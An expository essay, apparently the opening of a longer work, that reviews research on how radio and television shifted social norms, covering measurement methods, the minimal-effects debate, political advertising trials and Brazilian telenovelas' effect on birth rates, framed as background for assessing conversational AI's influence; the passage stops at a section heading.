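# Broadcast media's measured effects on social norms, and what they suggest about the moral influence of conversational AI

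## Social norms, and how a broadcast's effect on them is measured

Broadcasting sends the same programme from one place to many people at once. Radio reached mass audiences from the 1920s and television from the middle of the twentieth century, and for decades there were few broadcasters. Indonesians outside the capital had a single government television station until 1993. Researchers have credited such stations with lowering birth rates, raising the status of women and easing prejudice, and have blamed some for inciting killing.

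The record of broadcasting's effects on social norms matters again because a few companies now run chatbots whose reach is similar to or greater than that of the few central broadcasters. Each of the largest chatbots reaches hundreds of millions of people or more. Broadcasting may be a poor guide to their influence, since a station sends everyone the same words while a chatbot writes a new reply for each user. Judging how well the comparison fits requires first knowing what the broadcasters did to social norms, which is hard to measure.

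### Norms and beliefs

A social norm is a group's shared understanding of what people do or should do. A descriptive norm is what people believe others in their group actually do. A prescriptive norm, which psychologists also call an injunctive norm, is what people believe others in their group approve of. In their work on littering, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued for separating the two in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* because they sometimes conflict. A personal belief is what someone thinks is true or right, whatever others think.

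Student drinking shows how personal beliefs, descriptive norms and prescriptive norms can differ. A student may have private misgivings about heavy drinking (a personal belief) but think that most students drink heavily (a descriptive norm) and approve of it (a prescriptive norm). If most students are in this position, they will all go on drinking to fit in with a view that few of them hold. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) brought students together to talk about campus drinking and hear what their peers thought. *Engineering social change using social norms* (Prentice and Paluck, 2020) reports that these talks reduced heavy drinking most among the students who were most open to social influence. This is what one would expect if the talks worked by weakening the norm.

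An experiment in Saudi Arabia gives clear evidence that mistaken beliefs about a norm can hold back behaviour. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed 500 married men in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, then offered every man a choice between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The service was chosen by 23 percent of the men who were not told the figure, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were. Three to five months later, 6 percent of the wives in the first group had applied for a job outside the home, and the share was 10 points higher in the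 second. The sample was too small to show whether more of them had found work. Since most of the men already approved of women working, the correction most likely changed their estimate of their neighbours' opinions and not their own views.

A broadcast can change what people do in at least two ways. It can convince them, or it can change what they think others do and approve of. A survey has to ask about these separately, which is harder than the definitions suggest. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) tested a radio drama in Rwanda. To measure personal belief, she asked whether marriage between people of different regions, religions or ethnic groups contributes to peace. To measure the norm, she asked whether people advise their own children to marry only within the group. But she also counted "It is naive to trust" as a norm item, and many readers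 would take it for a personal belief. When a study reports that norms changed and beliefs did not, it is worth checking how the items were worded.

### The trouble with comparing viewers and non-viewers

Surveying people who watch a programme and people who do not is a misleading way to measure its effect, because people choose what they watch. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, gives the example of a village whose incompetent head organises few social groups, so the villagers have little else to do and watch more television. A survey would find that heavy viewers belong to fewer groups, which could be mistaken for an effect of television when the lack of groups had caused the viewing.

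Researchers can compare people of the same age, income and schooling, but this accounts only for the differences they thought to record. They therefore need differences in exposure that the audience did not choose. Some arise because signals reached places at different times or because hills blocked reception in some villages. In other studies, researchers assigned exposure at random.

### Signals that arrive at different times

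Television stations usually opened region by region, so for some years only part of a country's population had the signal. Researchers can use this staggered rollout to estimate a broadcast's effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome, such as births per 100 women per year, in places that received the broadcast with the change in places that did not.

| | Before | After | Change |
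|---|---|---|---|
| Places without the signal | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Places with the signal | 10 | 8.5 | −1.5 |

Births fell by 1.5 per 100 women in the places with the signal and by 1 in the places without it, so the estimated effect is −1.5 − (−1) = −0.5 births per 100 women. Looking only at the places with the signal would attribute the whole fall of 1.5 to television, which is three times the estimated effect. The method also works when the places had different birth rates from the start. If the places with the signal had begun at 12 births and fallen to 10.5, they would still have had more births than the others after television came. Comparing only those later rates would make television appear to raise birth rates, but the difference between the changes would still be −0.5.

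The figure equals the signal's effect only if births would have changed by the same amount in both sets of places without the broadcast, an assumption economists call parallel trends. If stations opened first in towns that were growing richer, and births there would have fallen by 1.5 anyway, the calculation would still give −0.5 even though the broadcast had no effect.

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the broadcast, but they can check whether trends in the places being compared were similar beforehand. They repeat the calculation on years before the signal arrived, when the estimated effect should be zero. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, applied this test to a study of an American reality series and found an apparent effect on teenage births long before the series began. Passing the test is reassuring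 but isn't proof, because two sets of places can follow similar trends for years and then diverge when a recession hits one harder.

A broadcast's effect is easier to isolate when its signal reached different areas in different years, because another change is unlikely to have spread in the same pattern. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea's study of Brazilian television uses this kind of variation, as do several studies of American television. When a programme starts everywhere on the same day, researchers must instead use a stand-in for exposure, such as how popular the channel already was in each area. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this popularity is itself the result of people's choices.

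When a signal reaches places at different dates, a simple regression uses places that have long had it as a comparison for places that have just received it. If television is still lowering births in the early places, the method subtracts part of the effect it is meant to measure. Econometricians have developed estimators that avoid this problem, many of them since 2020, so older results may be biased by it.

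### Hills that block the signal

Hills between a village and a transmitter weaken reception, and villagers do not choose where the hills are. The terrain design therefore treats the resulting differences in reception as nearly random. Olken used it in Indonesia, and a study of hate radio during the Rwandan genocide later applied a similar method.

Olken surveyed more than 600 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. Broadcasters there had placed their transmitters to serve the big cities. He compared villages within the same district, held elevation and distance from towns fixed, and treated most of the remaining difference in reception as an accident of geography. To test this, he checked whether reception was related to 24 features of the villages, including schools, mosques and existing clubs. After he dropped two extreme subdistricts out of 155, none of the features was reliably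 related to the number of channels.

For each extra channel a village received, people spent 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, about 8 percent more. The village also had 7 percent fewer social groups, and the share of people who thought others could generally be trusted was nearly 4 percentage points lower, from an average of 25 percent. The political scientist Robert Putnam, among others, had argued that weaker social ties lead to worse government. Olken tested this by looking for missing money in village road projects, and found no more of it where reception was better.

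Villages behind hills might still differ from others in ways nobody recorded, so Olken ran a second test on national data. Private television spread outside the capital from 1993, which let him compare the same places before and after. He used an engineering model to estimate each place's signal strength with the hills in the way and with a clear line of sight. Holding the clear-sight strength fixed isolated the effect of terrain on the signal. By this measure, an extra channel cut the share of people taking part in any social group by 8 percentage points. The number of kinds of group in a village showed no reliable change, so the evidence that people took part less is much firmer than the evidence that groups disappeared.

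Places with good television reception also had good radio reception, so Olken could not separate their effects. He measured the effect of having more to watch and hear, whatever the programmes contained, and his design therefore cannot show how a particular message affects norms. Differences in reception caused by terrain can isolate the effect of a message only where a single station carries that message.

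### Random assignment

The surest method is to choose at random who receives the broadcast. Two large groups chosen this way will differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how much difference chance is likely to produce. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in the working-paper version of *Persuasion*, describe a rare case from politics. Gerber and colleagues persuaded a campaign for governor of Texas to start its television and radio advertising early in some media markets and late in others, chosen at random. Daily polling showed that the television advertisements strongly affected how voters rated the candidates.

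Few broadcasters will agree to choose at random who hears a programme. In Rwanda, Paluck's team instead took the programmes to listeners, playing a reconciliation drama to randomly chosen communities and a health drama to the rest. Because both groups met, listened and talked, a difference between them came from the content and not from the enjoyment of listening together.

### The persuasion rate

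Studies of votes, births and charity do not share a unit, so their results are hard to line up. Economists often convert them into a persuasion rate: the share of people reached, and not already convinced, whose behaviour or opinion a message changed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in the published *Persuasion*, write it as

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here T is the group offered the message and C is the comparison group. The shares of each group that behave as the message urges are y_T and y_C, and the shares that actually received the message are e_T and e_C. The share that would have behaved that way without the message is y_0. Researchers rarely know y_0, so they usually use y_C instead.

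The formula assumes that a share y_0 would act without the message. Of the rest, a share e hears the message, and a share f of those who hear it change their behaviour. In either group, then, y = y_0 + e × f × (1 − y_0), with f as a fraction. Subtracting the equation for C from the equation for T, solving for f and multiplying by 100 gives the formula.

In a 1998 door-to-door campaign in New Haven, turnout was 47.2 percent among households on the canvassers' list and 44.8 percent among the others, a gap of 2.4 points. The canvassers spoke to only 27.9 percent of the households on their list, and 55.2 percent of people would have stayed at home without them. So f = 100 × 0.024 / (0.279 × 0.552), or 15.6 percent. Although the gap in turnout was small, the campaign moved about one in six of the non-voters it met.

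DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the persuasion rate varies with the quality of the message and with what the audience already thought. It is also an average, so it does not show what one more hour of broadcasting would achieve. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a 2023 paper by the econometricians Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee, shows that the usual formula often overstates the share of people persuaded. A difference between rates of 5 and 8 percent probably means little, but a difference between 1 and 20 percent is more informative.

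In *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, Jun and Lee (2024) combine the persuasion rate with difference-in-differences. They point out that the average effect understates persuasion because it counts people who needed no persuading. In the invented birth figures, 9 of every 100 women in the places with the signal would have had a child that year without television. If television promotes smaller families, only those 9 were open to persuasion that year. It persuaded 0.5 of them, or 5.6 percent, whereas the average effect is half a birth per 100 women. This calculation assumes no backlash, meaning that no woman has a child because the programme annoyed her. If some do, 5.6 percent is a minimum.

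### Living within reach of a signal

That 5.6 percent is also calculated as if every woman within reach of the signal watched, but some people may own no set or never tune in. In Olken's Java survey, 70 percent of households had a television and 73 percent a radio. An extra channel led people to spend more time watching and listening, but it did not lead more households to buy a television. The gap between reach and audience can be far wider. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that where cable companies carried Fox News, the channel's audience grew by only 3.7 percent of people. The Republican share of the vote was only 0.4 points higher in those places, but because the extra audience was so small, the persuasion rate comes to 11.6 percent, using a version of the formula adapted to vote shares.

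Even reception is hard to measure. In the Java villages, Olken's own survey asked whether a channel came in clearly enough to watch, while a government census asked village heads only whether it could be received. When he used the census measure in the Java analysis, the links between reception and both viewing time and social groups disappeared. His national results rest on the census measure, which is a reason to rely more on the Java survey.

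Listening sessions like Paluck's let researchers confirm that people heard the broadcast, since 35 to 40 of the 40 people in each community came every month. The sessions don't show how many would have tuned in at home.

Dividing an effect by the share of people who watched gives the effect on viewers only if the programme did not affect anyone else. If only half the women in the invented example watched, this calculation would double the persuasion rate to about 11 percent. The assumption is a poor one for norms, which Prentice and Paluck describe as hypotheses that people keep testing against what they see others do. A woman with no television can notice that her neighbours are having fewer children, and follow them. Researchers call this a spillover, and where it occurs, dividing by the audience wrongly attributes changes among non-viewers to viewers. The estimate for the whole place,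 −0.5 births per 100 women, avoids this problem as long as the influence does not spread to places without the signal.

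## Surveys and early experiments: why researchers came to expect small effects

In the 1940s, researchers measured the effects of radio and film by interviewing the same people repeatedly, or by showing a film to some groups and not to others. They usually found that a film or campaign changed few minds. By 1960 many scholars accepted the minimal-effects view, that mass media mostly reinforce what audiences already think. Their evidence came largely from elections and other short campaigns, so it may be a poor guide to media's effects on social norms, which change over years or decades.

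### The hypodermic needle

Histories of the field often begin with an earlier belief that a message affects everyone in its audience the same way, like an injection. Textbooks call this the hypodermic needle theory or the magic bullet theory.

After the First World War, many people thought propaganda was powerful. The political scientist Harold Lasswell, who wrote a 1927 book on governments' use of it in the war, ranked it among the most powerful instruments of the modern world. Psychologists wrote about "suggestion", which William McDougall's *Introduction to Social Psychology* defined as getting someone to accept a claim with conviction without adequate logical grounds. Krcmar, Ewoldsen and Koerner point out in *Political Communication* that Freud's account of unconscious drives and the behaviourists' account of conditioning also encouraged a pessimistic view of how people make up their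 minds.

Most of the writers credited with the hypodermic model never explicitly argued for it. The name came later, from critics of the model. In *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957), Columbia University researcher Joseph Klapper described a shift away from the "hypodermic effect," a phrase he took from a 1954 book on voting. Early scholars feared propaganda, but few believed audiences were helpless.

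### Films for soldiers

During the Second World War the US Army showed recruits *Why We Fight*, a series of films that explained the war and were meant to make them more willing to fight it. A team of psychologists under Carl Hovland tested the films. In the main experiments, some companies of soldiers saw a film and similar companies did not, and both groups filled in anonymous questionnaires. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield published the results in 1949 as *Experiments on Mass Communication*.

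The recruits learned a great deal from the films. *The Battle of Britain*, for example, explained that the Royal Air Force had saved its planes from German bombing by scattering them around the edges of its airfields. About 78 percent of the men who saw it knew this afterwards, compared with 21 percent of those who had not seen it. Opinions about the war changed much less, and willingness to fight hardly changed at all. But the recruits had already heard about the war for months or years from newspapers, radio and their families, so the experiments measured the effect of one more film.

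Hovland's team also tested two radio programmes arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One gave only the arguments for a long war, and the other also mentioned those against. On average the two were about equally persuasive, but the one-sided programme was more persuasive to men who already agreed and the two-sided programme to men who did not. This gave later researchers a reason to suspect that a small average effect could hide larger effects on particular kinds of people.

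*Merton and Lazarsfeld* (Jeřábek, 2011) describes how the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton studied why programmes succeeded or failed. Listeners pressed a green button when they liked what they heard and a red one when they did not, and a machine recorded their responses on a roll of paper. An interviewer then asked the group about the moments that had pleased or annoyed them. Merton also used this method on army films. It could identify which scenes soldiers disliked, but researchers needed a comparison group to tell whether a film had changed the soldiers' views.

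### Voters and the people they talk to

The best-known early survey followed the 1940 presidential election in Erie County, Ohio, and was published as *The People's Choice* (1944), by Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet. Interviewers questioned a panel of 600 people every month from May to November. They questioned other groups only twice, to check whether repeated interviews were changing people's answers. The panel let the researchers see which individuals changed their minds, whereas separate polls would have shown only changes in the totals.

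Few people switched sides. Klapper reports that reinforcement, "or constancy of opinion", was about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, and nine times as common in a similar study of the 1948 election in Elmira, New York. But a voter who supported the same candidate in May and November could have been reinforced by the campaign or could have ignored it. Without a comparison group that the campaign did not reach, the ratio does not distinguish reinforcement from no effect. The voters also heard both parties. Klapper notes that opinions mostly stay the same when the media support both sides of an issue, which leaves open what happens when they support only one.

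Klapper explained the pattern partly by people's existing views. They tend to choose messages they agree with, interpret what they hear in line with what they think, and remember the parts that suit them. The groups they belong to also matter. Kelley and Volkart (1952) found in an experiment that people were more likely to reject a message that went against the norms of a group they belonged to, and there were signs that those who valued their membership most resisted it most. On this account, social norms help limit what a broadcast can do.

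Many people in Erie County also said that conversations had influenced them more than radio or newspapers had. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues suggested that ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to everyone else, a process that became known as the two-step flow. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld tested this idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), using interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, in 1945. Interviewers asked the women who or what had influenced their recent choices in shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, then tried to trace the people they named. The women generally described personal contacts as more influential than advertising. Katz and Lazarsfeld found opinion leaders at every level of society, and women who were consulted about fashion were not necessarily consulted about politics.

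People may remember a friend's advice more easily than a radio programme that made them both think about the subject, so these answers probably understate the media's influence. If the two-step flow is right, broadcasts normally also affect people who never heard them.

Klapper drew this research together in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), which developed the generalizations of the 1957 article. He held that the media are rarely sufficient to cause change, and that they work through other influences, such as existing opinions and group norms, which usually favour reinforcement. But he allowed for change where those influences were absent or favoured it. The 1957 article also dealt only with short-term campaigns, and set aside long-range effects "such as the building of religious values". Readers who remembered only the phrase "minimal effects" missed both this limit and the conditions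 under which Klapper allowed for change.

### The three conditions for strong propaganda

In their 1948 essay "Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action", Lazarsfeld and Merton had already described three conditions, any of which could make propaganda more effective.

Monopoly means nobody broadcasts the opposing view. The obvious case is a dictatorship that controls the radio, but the authors argued that a monopoly can also arise in a democracy. During the war, American stations carried appeals to buy war bonds, and no one went on air to argue against buying them. When two sides have similar access to the media, their efforts largely cancel out.

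Channelling, which Lazarsfeld and Merton called canalization, means directing an attitude or habit that people already have. Advertisers rarely have to persuade Americans to brush their teeth, only to choose a particular brand of toothbrush. Lazarsfeld and Merton thought deep attitudes such as racial prejudice were much harder to change, and warned against taking the success of advertising as evidence that mass media could change them.

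Face-to-face support, or supplementation, means that people discuss the message with others who back it. Supporters of Father Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a large radio following in the 1930s, met in local groups, and Soviet authorities organised places where people listened and talked together. Lazarsfeld and Merton believed that the Nazis, too, had depended on local organisation, rewards and violence as well as broadcasting.

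They thought these conditions rarely occurred together in peacetime America, so the media there tended to support existing arrangements. This is different from saying that media are weak. Jeřábek quotes Simonson and Weimann's reading of "limited effects" as limited conditions under which propaganda might be quite powerful.

Lazarsfeld and Merton also argued in the essay that publicly exposing violations of a social norm enforces it. People often know that others break a rule, and put up with it in private. When a newspaper exposes the behaviour, each reader knows that the others have read about it too, so anyone who stays silent seems to accept it. A broadcast could have this effect without changing anyone's personal beliefs.

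### The return of larger claims

From the 1970s, several researchers argued that earlier studies had looked for the wrong effects. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 election. The voters' ranking closely matched the amount of coverage each issue had received, with a correlation of about 0.97. McCombs and Shaw called this agenda-setting, meaning that the media influence which issues people think about, even if they do not decide people's opinions on them.

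Editors might equally have been covering what voters already cared about. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested this by adding stories about a chosen problem to recordings of television news and paying New Haven residents to watch them for a week. Viewers generally came to rate that problem as more important. Agenda-setting is compatible with minimal effects on votes, since someone can worry more about defence without changing party.

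In his cultivation theory, George Gerbner made the broader claim that years of watching television shape a person's picture of the world. Most earlier studies had asked whether a single message or type of programme changed people, while cultivation researchers looked at television as a whole (Museum of Broadcast Communications, *Audience Research*). Gerbner and Larry Gross (1976) argued that television is far more violent than real life, and that heavy viewers are more likely to think the world is dangerous.

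In 2021 a meta-analysis combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples, covering five decades of this research. The average correlation was 0.107 and fairly stable over the decades. If half of a population watched a lot of television and half believed that most people cannot be trusted, a correlation of that size would mean that about 55 percent of heavy viewers held the belief, against 45 percent of light viewers. For social media, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) found a similar average of 0.123 in *Cultivation and social media*, and lower figures where researchers had measured active use.

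A stable correlation can still mislead, because people choose how much television to watch. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald (1979) found that people in high-crime neighbourhoods of Toronto watched more television and were also more afraid of crime. When they accounted for neighbourhood, the link between viewing and fear largely disappeared. But comparing heavy and light viewers could also understate television's influence. If heavy viewers pass their ideas on to light viewers, the difference between the two groups shrinks even as television affects everyone. Pooling hundreds of correlations does not remove a bias they share, so the meta-analyses cannot show which error is larger.

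Scholars have also disagreed about whether newer media would bring minimal effects back. W. Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar (2008) argued that as audiences fragment, people can choose news that matches their politics or avoid news entirely, so messages will mostly reinforce existing views. R. Lance Holbert, R. Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason (2010) replied that reinforcement is itself an effect, because strongly held attitudes last longer and predict behaviour better than weak ones. They also disputed how selective people are, since people who seek out agreeable news don't necessarily avoid everything else, and suggested that people may think harder about material they have chosen. Part of the dispute is over what counts as an effect. If a station converts no one but makes its audience surer of a norm, its effect is minimal by Bennett and Iyengar's standard but important by their critics'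 standard.

### Trials of political advertising

Randomised trials have since given the minimal-effects view much better evidence than the Erie County survey could. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on letters, calls, visits and advertisements in American campaigns. They then added nine studies of their own, in which canvassers spoke to voters at their doors. The 40 earlier experiments gave these average effects on voters' choices, in percentage points:

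| Setting | Average effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

Close to a general election, the best estimate was that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts. The nine new studies found an average effect of zero. Earlier contact sometimes persuaded voters at first, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by what voters already know. In a general election, voters know the candidates' parties and have heard both sides, while a ballot measure comes with no party label. The estimate for ballot measures is much more certain than the one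 for primaries, whose interval includes zero. Only two of the 29 estimates for the last two months before election day concerned television, so they provide little evidence about broadcasting.

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed 34,000 people either television-style presidential advertisements or one for car insurance over 29 weeks of the 2016 campaign. A campaign advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero. Unlike Hovland's radio programmes, the advertisements had fairly similar effects on different kinds of viewer, so large opposing effects were not cancelling out. But each person saw only one or two advertisements, in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, and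 the study did not measure the effect of a whole campaign.

Later work found somewhat larger immediate effects. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every test that one company ran for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement moved votes by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the presidential race. Respondents answered straight after watching. In an appendix, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that effects in such surveys are about 100 times as large as effects in the field. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* does not change that ratio.

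The closest thing to a test of an entire campaign is *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), which studied about 63,000 users before the 2020 election and removed all political advertisements from some of their feeds for six weeks. The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw 23 of these advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or votes. However, the campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters, and more often asked for money than tried to persuade. The result is therefore better evidence of how campaigns use these platforms than of what a sustained attempt to change minds could achieve.

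### From votes over weeks to norms over decades

These trials leave little doubt that a few more advertisements late in an American presidential race change very few votes. It is harder to apply that result to norms, partly because norms can change over decades. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that the gap between Americans' feelings towards their own party and the other one has widened by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, or almost 0.9 by 2020. If a single cause had produced all of that change at a steady rate, it would account for only 0.0024 standard deviations in six weeks. Their trial could rule out only effects larger than 0.043, about 18 times as much. A six-week trial of this size could therefore miss an influence that greatly changed opinion over forty years.

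Whether small effects add up depends on how much of each one lasts. Suppose a weekly programme moves support for a norm by 0.05 percentage points. If nothing faded, support would rise by 52 points in twenty years. If half of the accumulated effect faded each week, the total would never pass 0.1 points. The effects of political advertising seem to fade quickly, which counts against simple accumulation. Changes in norms might last longer, since people who change their behaviour give their neighbours a reason to change theirs, but this needs evidence.

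Randomising individuals also misses part of any effect on norms. In the Facebook trial, people who stopped seeing political advertisements still lived among people who saw them. If the advertisements had changed everyone's idea of what others approved of, they could have affected both groups, and comparing the groups would have missed the shared effect. The design is well suited to studying a private choice between two candidates.

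It is also unusually hard to persuade people in elections, because both sides advertise and most voters already have a party. Lazarsfeld and Merton would have expected weak effects there, and Kalla and Broockman's explanation implies stronger effects where people have no obvious side to take. A television drama about family size may face no organised opposition. Measuring its effect requires comparing whole communities over several years, and the longer the comparison runs, the more likely it is that something other than the programme will cause differences between them.

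## Television's arrival in Brazil: telenovelas, births and divorce

Brazil's largest television network, Rede Globo, reached different parts of the country in different years, mostly between 1970 and 1991, so economists can compare whole communities over a long period. Globo's most popular programmes were telenovelas, or novelas, evening soap operas that run for several months and then end. Most of the heroines had no children, at a time when the average Brazilian woman had several. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) tested whether the novelas helped to lower the birth rate.

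### A network with the government's backing

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) describe Globo's history in an earlier draft of the same paper. The military took power in 1964 and saw television as a way to unify the country, develop markets and control political information. It subsidised credit for people buying sets and chose one network, Globo, as its partner. Globo began broadcasting in 1965 and had an agreement with the American company Time-Life that gave it marketing skills its rivals lacked. The share of households with a television rose from 8 percent in 1970 to 81 percent in 1991. Of the 3,659 areas the researchers divided Brazil into, 4 had Globo's signal in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991.

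Brazilian governments awarded broadcasting licences partly for political reasons. João Figueiredo, the last military president, had absolute power over licences and used them to reward allies. José Sarney's civilian government then gave many licences to companies linked to members of Congress, who later voted to lengthen Sarney's term. Fernando Henrique Cardoso's government did much the same with relay stations in the 1990s, before a vote on allowing presidents to stand for re-election.

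This history helps La Ferrara and her colleagues, because a politician rewarding an ally is unlikely to be thinking about the local birth rate. But it is only partly reassuring, because Globo earned its money from advertising and reached the most developed parts of Brazil first, where families were already smaller.

### The families on screen

A typical novela had 60 to 80 million viewers, from every social class. Globo set its stories in places viewers would recognise, and the characters spoke everyday Portuguese and celebrated national holidays on the same days as the audience. Until the early 1990s Globo also had a near-monopoly, a condition that Lazarsfeld and Merton had thought would strengthen propaganda.

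The researchers recorded the age, marital status and number of children of the leading female character in each of the 115 novelas that Globo showed in its two most popular time slots between 1965 and 1999. Among leading women aged 50 or below, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. In Globo's first decade, the leading woman was childless in all but two of the novelas.

These figures exaggerate the contrast with real families, because the heroine of a love story is often single. Only 27 percent of the younger heroines were married. Of the married ones, 41 percent had no children and 33 percent had one. That is still far fewer children than the Brazilian norm, although these figures come from only 24 novelas.

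Nobody seems to have planned the telenovelas as a campaign for small families. The military government wanted more people in remote border areas, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Some writers opposed the regime and used their plots to criticise traditional values and show women with jobs and lives of their own, but the novelas did not deal directly with family planning. The fictional families were small partly because a plot usually followed four or five of them, and a writer could not keep track of many children in each. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015), in *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media*, therefore describe the fall in births as a by-product of entertainment.

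In a 1994 focus group, a researcher asked Brazilian women to use photographs and drawings to portray the families they saw on television and the families of ordinary people. They portrayed the television families as small, rich and happy, and the ordinary ones as poor and unhappy, with more children. The women evidently did not think television showed how most Brazilians lived. If novelas influenced them, it was probably more by making a small family look desirable than by changing the descriptive norm, their idea of what other people did.

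### Following the signal from place to place

La Ferrara and her colleagues used the location, opening year and signal range of each Globo station to work out which areas had the signal in each year. Municipal borders changed over time, so they used slightly larger areas with constant borders. They dropped the largest of these, where a signal might reach only one part, which left 3,475 areas.

They first used the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991 to calculate the average number of children that women aged 15 to 49 in each area had ever had. They then estimated an equation of this form:

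y_jt = μ_j + λ_t + γG_jt + βX_jt + ε_jt

Here y_jt is the average number of births in area j in year t. μ_j is a constant for each area that accounts for anything about it that does not change, and λ_t is a constant for each year that accounts for whatever affected the whole country. G_jt equals 1 if the area had Globo's signal that year and 0 otherwise. X_jt stands for characteristics that changed over time, such as wealth, schooling, marriage rates and the number of doctors and nurses, and ε_jt is whatever remains unexplained. γ is the effect of the signal. The equation applies the difference-in-differences method to thousands of areas at once.

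The 2008 draft contains the estimates with and without these adjustments:

| What the comparison accounts for | Difference in births per woman where Globo had arrived |
|---|---|
| The national trend | −0.30 |
| Also lasting differences between states | −0.06 |
| Also lasting differences between areas | −0.03 |
| Also changes in wealth, schooling, health care and so on | −0.03 |

About nine-tenths of the original gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between places, because Globo had mostly gone where women already had fewer children. A simple comparison of places with and without the signal would have overstated television's effect about tenfold.

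The second analysis followed individual women year by year. The census did not ask when each woman had given birth, so the researchers worked it out from the ages of the children living with her. A woman interviewed in 1991 with children aged 2 and 7 must have given birth in about 1989 and 1984. The researchers reconstructed births for 1979 to 1991, using only children under 12, who would rarely have left home. To allow for pregnancy, they counted a woman as exposed only if the signal had arrived by the previous year. For women under 25, whose children should nearly all have been at home, the reconstructed number of births matched the number they reported in 96 percent of cases.

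### How much of the fall in births television explains

In the published article, a woman living within reach of Globo's signal was 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year. This was a 5 percent reduction from the average, about the same as the difference associated with 1.6 more years of schooling. In the 2008 draft, the estimated effect was slightly larger, at 0.6 points, and was compared to two more years of schooling.

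The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at a given year's birth rates. In Brazil it fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 4.4 in 1980 and 2.9 in 1991. If Globo's signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth by 0.5 percentage points in each of the 35 years from age 15 to 49, she would have about 0.18 fewer children. Roughly half of the areas gained the signal between 1980 and 1991, so on this rough calculation Globo's spread lowered the national rate by about 0.09, or 6 percent of the fall of 1.5 over those years. DellaVigna and La Ferrara report a similar figure from the article, about 7 percent of the fall in the probability of giving birth.

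More than nine-tenths of the fertility decline therefore had other causes. Brazilian women limited their families mainly through sterilisation and the contraceptive pill, but these are not an alternative explanation to television, since a woman who wanted fewer children because of a novela would also have needed contraception. Rising education is an alternative explanation, and La Ferrara and her colleagues accept that it may account for a large share of the decline. Still, 7 percent of one of the world's fastest fertility declines is a large effect for light entertainment. DellaVigna and La Ferrara call the media's influence on families "one of the clearest cases of substantial media impacts", although La Ferrara was assessing her own work.

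The effect varied by age. The researchers found no reliable effect among women aged 15 to 24. In the 2008 draft, the signal reduced the chance of a birth by about 8 percent for women aged 25 to 34 and about 11 percent for those aged 35 to 44. This matches how the national birth rate fell, which was mostly because women stopped having children sooner, not because they started much later. In both 1970 and 1991 the average woman had one child by the age of 24, but women in their early thirties had had 4.4 children in 1970 and 3.2 in 1991.

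The effect was also larger for poorer and less educated women. According to the draft, a woman with no schooling was 1.4 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year if she had the signal. The difference shrank by about 0.2 points with each year of schooling, a rate at which it would disappear between seven and eight years of schooling. The researchers suggest that educated women already knew of other ways to live from books and the people they met. Less educated women also had more children to begin with, which left more room for a fall.

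The estimate of 0.03 births per woman covers all women within reach of the signal, including those who didn't watch. Over the three censuses, an average of 41 percent of households owned a television. If all of those households and no others had watched Globo, the effect on viewers would have been 0.07 births per woman. But people without a set could watch at a neighbour's house, so the figure for the whole area is safer. The researchers drew a circle around each transmitter and ignored hills, so some places they counted as having Globo must have had poor reception. This would usually make the effect look smaller than it was.

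### Were births already falling?

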